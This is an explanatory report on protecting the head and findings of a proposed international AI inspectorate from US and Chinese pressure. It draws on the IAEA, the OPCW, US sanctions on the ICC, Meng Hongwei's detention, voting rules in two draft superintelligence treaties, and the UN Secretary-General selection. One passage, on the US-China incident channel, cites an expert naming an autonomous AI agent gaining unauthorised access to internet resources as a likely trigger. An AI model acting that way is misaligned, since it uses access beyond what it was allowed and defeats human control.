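# Protecting the head and findings of an international AI inspectorate from United States and Chinese pressure

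## What an AI inspectorate would be and where proposals stand

An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). It would inspect sites, monitor equipment and analyse what states declare about their own activity. No such body exists as of late November 2026. Most proposals copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out a convention in force since 1997. At least two draft AI treaties set out such a body in legal articles.

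Independence is the difficult part of designing an inspectorate. Its head, usually titled Director-General, must be able to report unwelcome facts about a powerful member and remain in office afterwards, and those facts must reach the other members unaltered. For AI, the powerful members would be the United States and China, which have the most to inspect and the most means of pressuring the inspector.

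### What inspectors would do

Suppose states agree to limit the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Training one means running many thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) together for weeks or months, usually in a very large data centre. Inspection is conceivable because few firms can make the chips, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity and are visible in satellite images.

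Each state would first declare to the inspectorate where its large data centres are, how many chips each one holds, and which training runs above an agreed size it intends to permit. Staff would compare these declarations with satellite images and trade records. Inspectors would then visit some of the sites, count the chips and look for traces of what the machines had been doing. That last task is the hard one because chips training a new model look, to a visitor, much like chips answering customers' questions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements and their lessons for AI, lists verification methods first among the subjects that need more research.

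Alongside the visits, an inspectorate could track chips from the factory to each successive owner, so that no state could build up an undeclared stock. START I, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, offers a partial precedent. It allowed each side to keep inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities, where they examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. A permanent post at the gate of a data centre might work in a similar way, although chips are much smaller than missiles and so easier to hide.

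Proposals differ in what an inspectorate would do. Wasil and colleagues found earlier proposals for AI institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised development or certify national regulators. A body that only certified regulators would rely on national inspectors and check their work, and might never enter a data centre itself.

States have sometimes managed without an inspectorate, with mixed results. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other, and a joint commission could settle disputes only when both agreed. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the latest of these treaties, in February 2023. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June, and no third party could continue the inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection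 process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. An inspectorate can miss secret programmes too. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, but once the IAEA knew where to look, it sent inspectors who answered to neither side.

### Members, council and secretariat

Both model agencies have three organs. The first is a plenary body of all member states, called the General Conference at the IAEA (178 members in 2024) and the Conference of the States Parties at the OPCW (193). The second is the executive council, a smaller group of member states that supervises daily work between plenary meetings because the plenary is too large to do it. The third is the secretariat, the permanent staff who work under the head.

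The IAEA's executive council, the Board of Governors, has 35 seats. Thirteen go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The OPCW's Conference elects an Executive Council of 41 members. According to Wasil and colleagues, such arrangements tend to give extra weight to technically advanced states and spread the remaining seats across regions. If the founders of an AI inspectorate followed the IAEA's practice, the United States and China could expect seats on its council from the start.

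The IAEA's Board chooses the Director General, and the General Conference approves the choice. The post carries more power than its title suggests, because the Director General manages the staff, appoints many senior officials, oversees the recruitment and training of inspectors, and reports to both the Board and the General Conference.

### Technical findings and compliance judgments

A technical finding is a statement of what inspectors measured or observed, e.g., that 30,000 chips ran for two months at a named site that the state had not declared. A compliance judgment is a decision about whether such a finding amounts to a breach of the agreement. The finding alone does not establish a breach, because the state may answer that the chips were running several smaller jobs, each below the agreed limit, or that it made a clerical error and has since corrected it. Someone has to decide whether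 the answer is good enough, and that decision is legal and political as well as technical.

The IAEA gives these tasks to different organs. Its inspectors report their findings to the Board of Governors. If the Board believes that a state is not complying, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency itself, can impose sanctions or resort to military action. The head of an AI inspectorate built on this model would control the findings, through the staff who produce them, and leave the judgment on compliance to the governing council. Everyday language blurs this distinction. Wasil and colleagues, for example, write that the IAEA found Iran in violation of its obligations, although under the procedure they describe that conclusion belongs to the Board.

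The head still has considerable influence. Whoever chooses the inspectors and signs the reports can affect, without casting a vote, whether the council receives a finding, how clear it is and when it arrives. The council has nothing to judge without a finding, and a vague or late one gives it an excuse to delay.

Findings can also matter when a great power disregards them. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran at first kept to the deal's limits, and IAEA reports confirmed this. The United States did not return, but because of the reports the other parties, including Russia and China, could keep supporting the deal without relying on Iran's word.

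The United Nations already has an AI body that keeps evidence separate from decisions, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026 and made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence function, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections.

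### Why the United States and China weigh more than other members

According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's report estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The count omits smaller installations, but an inspectorate would have to begin with the largest ones. Most frontier developers are in the same two countries: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek in China. If both countries stayed out, inspectors would miss most of the activity the agreement was meant to cover. The absence of almost any other state would matter far less. The main exceptions are the places that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

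The nuclear model is a poor guide to which states an AI inspectorate should inspect. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, while the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, open only the facilities they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with states that the IAEA largely leaves alone. The OPCW is a closer model in this respect because it can send inspectors to any member state.

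The United States and China would also want different things from an inspectorate. The American government believes it is ahead and intends to stay there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced one it could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the American broadcaster VOA reported. A register of the world's AI chips would help the officials who enforce American export controls as much as it would help an inspectorate, so China would have good reason to ask who could read it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United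 States, for its part, rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information, and AI developers guard their models at least as closely.

### The position in late November 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters on 13 May 2026 that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane compares it with the IAEA and suggests building it by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's model-testing office, with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and it was unclear whether they would welcome this proposal. The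 proposal also leaves open whether the body would be independent. National institutes answer to their own governments, and linking them does not by itself create a secretariat that answers to all members. Having one of the inspected states lead the body would take it even further from the IAEA's arrangement, in which the Board and the General Conference choose the head together.

China has gone further towards founding an organisation, though apparently not an inspectorate. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, with Shanghai as the tentative seat. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation, which would not require inspectors or findings. The United States signed a statement with 34 other nations in favour of a pro-growth approach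 to AI at a June summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

The request that comes closest to an inspectorate is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This wording is cautious, since "explore" commits nobody to a treaty and an institution could enable verification by lending states its methods and experts without sending its own inspectors. The text does not mention a head, a council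 or a budget.

No American or Chinese leader appears on the list released with the launch, nor does any leader from France, Britain, Japan or India, although the statement remains open for endorsement. The signatories include several middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with enough money, expertise or control of supply chains to affect AI governance. They could found an institution among themselves, but according to the panel's figures, most of the world's largest AI supercomputers would be outside its reach.

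A few days later, in late September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House, and their governments then agreed to hold bilateral talks on AI. The American side calls these the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments would also set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

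An incident channel has some parts of an inspectorate's reporting system. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff. He said a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Even if the channel worked, it would carry only what each government chose to share, and no outsider would check whether a report was complete.

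Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthroughs in November, and McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. Bessent set out a somewhat fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent, and two Chinese ministries objected.

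Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The most definite result is an oral agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent on CNBC the next day, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urges closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but reads more as an appeal than a commitment. None of these accounts describes a separate formal session of the dialogue.

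Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. During the same trip he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", a position that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's. The two remarks are consistent if Trump has in mind a private arrangement between two governments, but such an arrangement would give an international inspectorate no role.

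It is also unclear how anyone would check the military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how compliance would work. The evidence would be in command procedures and military software, which states are far less likely to show a foreign inspector than a count of chips. The two presidents may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May 2027 for the second and, under its present mandate, last time.

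## How a powerful state puts pressure on an inspectorate

A government that fears a finding can try to prevent, soften or delay it, or punish the people who produced it. Only members can apply pressure by voting, withholding contributions or threatening to leave. Other methods work just as well for non-members, and the founders of an inspectorate can do least about those.

### The channels of pressure

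A powerful state can first apply pressure when the head is appointed. Wasil and colleagues note that a candidate for Director General of the IAEA needs a two-thirds majority of the Board. If all 35 governors vote, twelve of them can therefore block anyone they expect to be troublesome. Under a consensus rule, one state's objection is enough. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technologies, decides by consensus, and Russia's critics accuse it of blocking updates to the control lists on its own. A state that can block an appointment can reject firm candidates until the other states accept a mild one, and anyone who hopes for the job has a reason to avoid offending that state years in advance.

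Forcing out a head is usually harder, but a state can do it to one who has already shown independence. In 2002, the OPCW's members dismissed Director-General José Bustani at the urging of the United States. A large contributor can also withhold money without mentioning any finding, forcing the inspectorate to cancel visits and leave posts unfilled.

A government can also try to change the text of a finding instead of putting pressure on the head. Before the council sees a finding, it goes to the leader of the inspection team, the lawyers, the head's office and probably the inspected state, which will want to comment on the facts. At any of these stages, someone can change "a training run" to "activity that may include training", move the chip count to a confidential annex or ask for another month of analysis. Each change can look like ordinary scientific caution, so outsiders seldom know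 whether pressure caused it.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor over an investigation into alleged crimes by American soldiers in Afghanistan. The court has since given that investigation a lower priority, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). The sanctions may have influenced that decision, but a prosecutor who was short of staff might have made the same choice without them.

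A state can refuse inspectors access, as Russia did under New START, so that the council receives no finding. It can also withdraw from the agreement. If the United States withdrew, most of the world's large-scale AI computing would be beyond the inspectorate's reach. Other members would concede a good deal to prevent that, so threatening to withdraw may be more useful to Washington than withdrawing.

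Rules on voting, budgets and publication can limit most of these forms of pressure, but they don't protect a head who has been detained or whose bank has closed her account. In recent years, the United States and China have each used this kind of personal coercion once at a well-known international organisation.

### China's detention of Interpol's president

Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, through which national police forces cooperate, while also serving as China's vice-minister for public security. He left Lyon, where Interpol is based, for China in late September 2018 and disappeared. On 25 September he sent his wife a knife emoji, according to OCCRP's *China Detains Interpol Head Over Bribery Allegations* (2018).

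Interpol first called the disappearance a matter for the French and Chinese authorities, in its *Media statement concerning Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018) of 5 October. The next day its secretary general, Jürgen Stock, said in a further Interpol statement (2018) that he had asked China for clarification through law enforcement channels. On 7 October Interpol received a resignation from the Chinese authorities, who had still not revealed where Meng was, as the advocacy group Human Rights Watch noted in *Interpol's Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief* (2018). The authorities then announced that they were holding him on suspicion of bribery.

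Interpol immediately treated the resignation as valid. Its *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018) named the senior vice-president, Kim Jong Yang of South Korea, as acting president and set an election for November to fill the remaining two years of the term. Stock later said he had no reason to suspect that anyone had forced the resignation. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that he also argued that Interpol had to accept China's sovereign decision because Meng was no longer a delegate of his country.

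The damage to Interpol's daily work appears to have been small, mainly because Stock, as secretary general, ran the organisation full time and the president did not. Detaining the head of an inspectorate built like the IAEA would do far more harm, because the IAEA's head runs its staff. The public case against Meng concerned bribery, not Interpol's decisions, so his detention is weak evidence that China punishes international officials for their work. It is much stronger evidence that a state can easily do so, since China removed the president of a major organisation in about two weeks and no other member had a say.

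Part of the remedy follows from Stock's reasoning. Meng's office depended on his standing as a national delegate, and he held a government post at home throughout his term. An inspectorate could bar its head from holding any national office. It could also let a resignation take effect only after the head confirms it to the council in person, outside territory the head's own government controls. This rule would not free a detained head, and a deputy would have to run the inspectorate in the meantime. But the post would not fall vacant, so the detaining state would gain less.

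The staff are vulnerable too, because a Chinese or American inspector has relatives, property and perhaps a future career at home, and the home government has power over all of them. An inspectorate might therefore choose a head from neither country. That would protect against detention at home, but not against sanctions, which the United States has imposed on ICC officials.

### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

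The ICC has 125 member states, which do not include the United States, China or Russia. It claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory even if the suspect comes from a non-member. On this basis it opened the Afghanistan investigation and, in November 2024, issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former Defence Minister Yoav Gallant over the war in Gaza. The United States used its position in world finance to put pressure on the court, since it had no vote in the court's assembly, no contribution to withhold and no membership to give up.

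President Trump authorised sanctions by executive order in February 2025, and the first target was the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Four judges followed, two of whom had taken part in the proceedings that led to the Netanyahu warrant and two in those that authorised the Afghanistan investigation, according to TRT World's *US slaps sanctions on four ICC judges over Israel, US cases*. In August 2026 the State Department added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. By then the list covered Khan, both deputy prosecutors and nine of the 18 judges, according to the Associated Press's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

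The sanctions bar these officials from the United States, freeze any assets they have there and cut them off from the American financial system. In practice, the effects extend much further, because banks and companies elsewhere tend to drop a person under US sanctions when they could lose their own access to American banks, as Human Rights Watch explains in *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Citizenship of a third country also failed to protect Akane, who is Japanese, and the first four judges, who came from Slovenia, Benin, Peru and Uganda. China cannot apply financial pressure as widely, because far fewer foreign banks depend on access to the Chinese system.

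On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. Temporary licences let members keep paying their contributions, and the court keep paying salaries and rent, until 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington could adjust the measures if the court and its members addressed American concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six months an ultimatum. The group is suing the US government over the sanctions, so it is a party to the dispute, but Rubio's own description of the terms is similar.

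The sanctions have so far disrupted the court's work and made its judges' lives harder, but the judges have not withdrawn the decisions that Washington most objects to. The court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because officials under sanctions might have been unable to attend. Associated Press' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reports that a project to provide medical care to victims has fallen more than a year behind because a partner organisation withdrew. Managers have had to find new banks, insurers and software instead of supporting investigations. Yet the trial of former Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November as planned, and the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant remain in force.

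They have had more effect on the member states. Diplomats have discussed limiting the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state from non-member countries, and one idea would exempt soldiers on international missions, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. None of this had become a concrete proposal by the end of November. An amendment to the court's founding treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the members and then ratification, and a vote is very unlikely before December 2027. Seven countries have also decided to leave within a year. Chad cited the United States as a reason, but other departures have different explanations. Tajikistan, for example, gave notice after twice failing to arrest the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants. Pressure on individual officials can therefore sway the governments that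 own the institution even when the officials themselves don't give in.

The court had some time to prepare. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid its staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, and that Japan, its largest contributor, paid its annual share early. Banking remains the most urgent problem, and one option under discussion is for the European Central Bank to handle the court's funds. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are challenging the sanctions in American courts. The court's registrar has also asked the European Union to prepare its blocking statute, a law meant to shield European companies from the effects of foreign sanctions.

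An AI inspectorate would probably depend even more on American suppliers, since its analysts would need cloud computing, chips and satellite images as well as bank accounts. Alternatives would be much easier to arrange when the inspectorate is founded than in the six months before a deadline.

### Insulation, immunity and the danger of an unaccountable head

An inspectorate is insulated if no state can punish its head, its staff or the organisation for what they find, though a state may still dispute the finding. A practical check on a state's reason for acting is to ask whether it would have done the same if the finding had gone in its favour. The American sanctions clearly fail this check. Gulf News' *US sanctions ICC chief Tomoko Akane of Japan* reports that Rubio's stated ground for the August measures was that the two officials had "directly engaged" in efforts to investigate or prosecute.

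Immunity is a legal exemption, typically from arrest or lawsuits over acts that are part of an official's job. It does not help a judge who has lost access to her credit cards. If it is too broad, it can also protect an official from being held accountable for conduct unrelated to any finding. An insulated head has no such protection and can still lose the post for taking bribes, harassing staff, fabricating data or accepting instructions from a government.

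Khan's dismissal shows how hard it can be to separate misconduct from politics. A member of his staff accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. He stepped back from his duties in May 2025, already under US sanctions. On 24 July 2026 the member states removed him by secret ballot, with 82 in favour, 13 against and 15 abstentions, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over allegations of sexual misconduct* (2026). Removal required 63 votes. Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reports that the president of the assembly described the matter as an internal workplace complaint. Washington welcomed the decision, which Khan's lawyer called a threat to the court's independence.

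The formal ground was misconduct, for which even an insulated head should be removable, and the United States had no vote. But the ballot was secret, so nobody can tell how many of the 82 governments voted on the evidence and how many were glad to be rid of a prosecutor who had brought them trouble. *International Criminal Court removes Karim Khan as chief prosecutor*, from the small outlet Cameroon Concord News, says that a panel of judges had reportedly concluded that the evidence did not establish misconduct, and that the assembly's steering body went ahead regardless. If that is accurate, the procedure let a political body override a judicial one on a question of fact. An inspectorate could have independent judges decide whether misconduct took place and let its members vote on dismissal only if the judges find that it did, though mistaken judges could then keep a bad head in office.

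A broader objection to insulating the head is that someone no state can punish may also be impossible to correct. Suppose inspectors misread a data centre's power records, and the head announces an undeclared training run when the centre was only being used to answer customers' questions. The rival power then uses the announcement to justify abandoning the agreement. Or suppose the head is honest about each site but keeps sending inspectors to the same country. The United States makes a version of this complaint about the ICC. Rubio calls the court politicised and accuses it of exceeding its mandate by pursuing people whose governments never accepted its jurisdiction.

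Punishment is a poor way to correct errors. A frozen bank account hurts an official just as much when the finding is right as when it is wrong, so it encourages officials to avoid angering powerful states rather than to measure more carefully. Correcting a wrong finding takes better evidence. The accused state should be able to see the data and publish an answer, and a second laboratory should repeat the analysis. The council can also decline to treat the finding as a breach. If the head is honest but not very good at the job, the members can choose someone else when the term ends.

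This reply works less well against a charge of bias in the choice of sites, because each inspection may be defensible even when the pattern is not. A fixed formula would leave the head less choice, but it would not end the argument. If inspectors visited the two powers in proportion to their shares of the largest AI supercomputers, they would make about five inspections in the United States for every one in China, and an American government might well regard that as partisan too.

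The ICC comparison is also limited because the United States never joined the court, whereas it would have to accept an AI inspectorate's authority before inspectors could enter its data centres. That consent would remove Washington's main legal complaint, but Washington would still have the means to coerce the inspectorate, and a government that later withdrew its consent could raise the complaint again.

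### Three situations to test a design against

A rule that protects the head from one government may be useless against two, or harmful when the two disagree. Protection works if a finding reaches all members promptly and unaltered and the head is still in office afterwards.

The simplest case is one-sided pressure. Inspectors find an undeclared training run in the United States or China, and that country's government wants the finding softened or suppressed, while the other government stays out or resists. The inspectorate then has a strong potential ally with votes and money. But the ally's help is risky, because Washington will see a finding that Beijing promotes as Chinese, and vice versa.

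Opposed pressure arises when each power accuses the other of a secret run and disputes the evidence against itself. Each wants the head to confirm its own accusation and dismiss the other's. Any finding will anger at least one of them, and a finding that both accusations are unproven may anger both. The findings are less likely to be buried in this case, because each government wants the evidence against the other published. The greater danger is deadlock, in which each power blocks the other's candidates for senior posts and rejects the other's experts until the inspectorate issues two rival reports or none.

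The United States and China may apply pressure jointly if inspectors find undeclared training runs in both countries and both governments want the findings kept quiet. They can agree on a smaller budget, a longer review of the draft or a more accommodating successor to the head, leaving only the middle powers and smaller states to object. They can do this without attacking the head in public.

The United States and China have already taken a common line on an international body. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that the ICC "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction", as quoted in JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit*. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit*.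 It also stresses state consent, which an AI inspectorate would have. Still, the two governments agreed on the declaration three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips.

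## Voting rules for appointing the head

A voting rule that makes it easy to block candidates lets one power keep out firm ones or leave the post empty, but if appointment is too easy, one power and its allies can install a head who will not challenge them.

### Two draft treaties

Two published drafts of an AI treaty handle this problem very differently. Both would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. The drafts share much of their wording, but their councils differ noticeably.

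The earlier draft, from September 2025, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an executive council of 15. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. A conference of all member states elects the other ten for two-year terms, with attention to geographic balance. No member has a veto. The council can appoint or recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, and it settles most other questions by simple majority.

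The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and appoints the head by consensus, so either government can reject every candidate. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that the head would run. The council could invite other states to join its debates and could later admit some as members. However, MIRI's shorter *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two powers.

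Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to consent to a change. They would centralise only a few tasks, such as updating the technical limits. The two countries would carry out much of the verification themselves, in parallel, and so give up less autonomy. Each would have its own evidence as well as the technical body's, so the head would matter less than the head of the IAEA does.

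The argument from speed is convincing when both powers want the same change. It is much weaker for appointments, because a single refusal can block them. Under the same rule, each new council member would add another veto. If each member would accept four out of five qualified candidates and judged them independently, two members would both accept 64% of the candidates, and five members would all accept about 33%. Real governments do not judge independently, and two rivals may well agree less often than this calculation suggests.

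Both drafts also give the head an emergency power that gives governments a reason to fight over the appointment. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs above 10^22. If waiting would create a security risk, the head could immediately change these limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The head could therefore make a planned training run illegal for a month before any government had voted, and neither draft's article on the institution forbids the head from issuing the same change again once it lapses.

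In the September draft, a simple majority of the council could extend a change ordered by the head beyond thirty days. In the November draft, either the United States or China could block the extension. Scher and colleagues' commentary suggests that one power might even be able to cancel a change during the thirty days, since any council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but the clause does not settle this. A government that fears such an order from a head friendly to its rival has a strong reason to demand a veto over the head's appointment.

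### How many votes block an appointment

Under the September draft, an appointment needs two-thirds of the 15 votes, or ten, so the blocking minority (the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision) is six. The United States or China alone would need five partners to block an appointment. Together they would need four, or three more if Russia joined them. Even if all five permanent members voted together, they would be one vote short.

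To appoint a head whom both powers oppose, ten of the other 13 members would have to vote in favour. The margin of three votes is fairly small, given how many governments depend on one power or the other for trade, loans or military protection.

These figures assume that two-thirds refers to all 15 members, which the draft leaves open. Its quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is also two-thirds of the council. If ten members attend and only those present count, seven can appoint and four can block, so the United States and China would need two partners to block an appointment. If all 15 seats count, an absence has the same effect as a vote against, and if only ten members attend, all ten must vote in favor to appoint.

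| Members attending | Needed to appoint, if all seats count | Needed to block, if all seats count | Needed to appoint, if only those present count | Needed to block, if only those present count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* avoids uncertainty about which members count towards a two-thirds majority by specifying members "present and voting" for some important votes of the agency's General Conference. The September AI draft uses the same phrase for votes on technical changes that the head proposes, but not for the appointment. One government could argue that the omission was deliberate and that all 15 seats count, while another could argue that it was an oversight and that only members present and voting count. If abstentions were also excluded, and ten members attended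 but four abstained, four votes would be enough to appoint the head. Replacing "two-thirds majority" with "ten votes in favour" would prevent the dispute.

Enlarging the council would barely change the share of other members that the United States and China would need as partners to block a two-thirds vote. They would need four of the 13 other members on a council of 15, ten of 33 on a council of 35 (the size of the IAEA's Board), and twelve of 39 on a council of 41 (the size of the OPCW's), which is about 30% in each case. But ten or twelve governments are harder to recruit discreetly than four, because any one of them may reveal the effort.

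A threshold below two-thirds would make it harder to block an appointment but easier for one power to capture the post. With a simple majority of eight on the 15-seat council, the two powers together would need six partners to block a candidate instead of four, but either power could install its own candidate with seven partners instead of nine. Two-thirds is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves a real risk of deadlock when the powers back rival candidates.

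### Vetoes in practice

The UN Security Council has the same split of seats as the September draft, five permanent and ten elected, but its permanent members have vetoes. To recommend a Secretary-General to the General Assembly, the Council needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. Its search for a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, therefore shows fairly directly what a veto changes.

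The Council began on 30 July with a straw poll, an informal secret ballot in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In 2016 it needed six such polls to settle on Guterres. The tenth poll of 2026, on 30 November, again produced no winner, and the Council had made no recommendation by early December. According to the leaked results in WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including only one from a permanent member.

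Grynspan's 11 votes would have been enough under the September draft's rule. The comparison is imperfect because governments may encourage a candidate in a straw poll when they expect someone else to block her. The two permanent members would also have lobbied harder without a veto, and they could have reached a blocking minority of six by winning over two of her supporters. Still, they would have had to persuade other governments, which a veto makes unnecessary.

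It is uncertain which permanent members are blocking which candidates, because their red ballots distinguish their votes from those of elected members but do not identify individual countries. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres*, citing the Guardian, names the United States and Russia as Grynspan's presumed opponents. Diplomatic sources in the Greek daily Ta Nea's *Παρασκηνιακές κινήσεις για άρση του αδιεξόδου για την επιλογή νέου γ.γ* (2026) identify Nusseibeh's remaining opponent as China, but a diplomat cited in Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* says it is probably Britain. A permanent member can therefore block a candidate for months without giving a reason or answering for it publicly.

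*Power, Process and Participation* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, describes how most permanent members resisted a proposal to publish poll results. They apparently argued that publicity would harden positions, cause deadlock and embarrass candidates with little support. These concerns are sensible in an early round, when governments are still exploring compromises, but after ten rounds secrecy has evidently not prevented deadlock. An inspectorate could keep its early polls secret but make the final vote open and require governments to give written reasons for any objection in it.

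The permanent members agreed more easily on the procedure than on the candidate. In October 2025 Russia announced that the five had agreed on a draft of the letter opening the selection, before the ten elected members had seen it. Security Council Report also found that the five had earlier objected jointly to putting the selection on a working group's agenda. The United States and China can evidently disagree over a candidate and still work together to keep the decision among a few states. If the founders of an AI inspectorate leave the council to work out the appointment procedure later, they should expect similar cooperation.

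Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and three permanent members of the Security Council opposed him in the tenth poll. Their reasons are unknown. Still, his candidacy shows that the head of an inspectorate may want another international post, and the inspected powers may be able to block that appointment too. A fair rule for appointing the head would not remove this incentive to avoid displeasing them.

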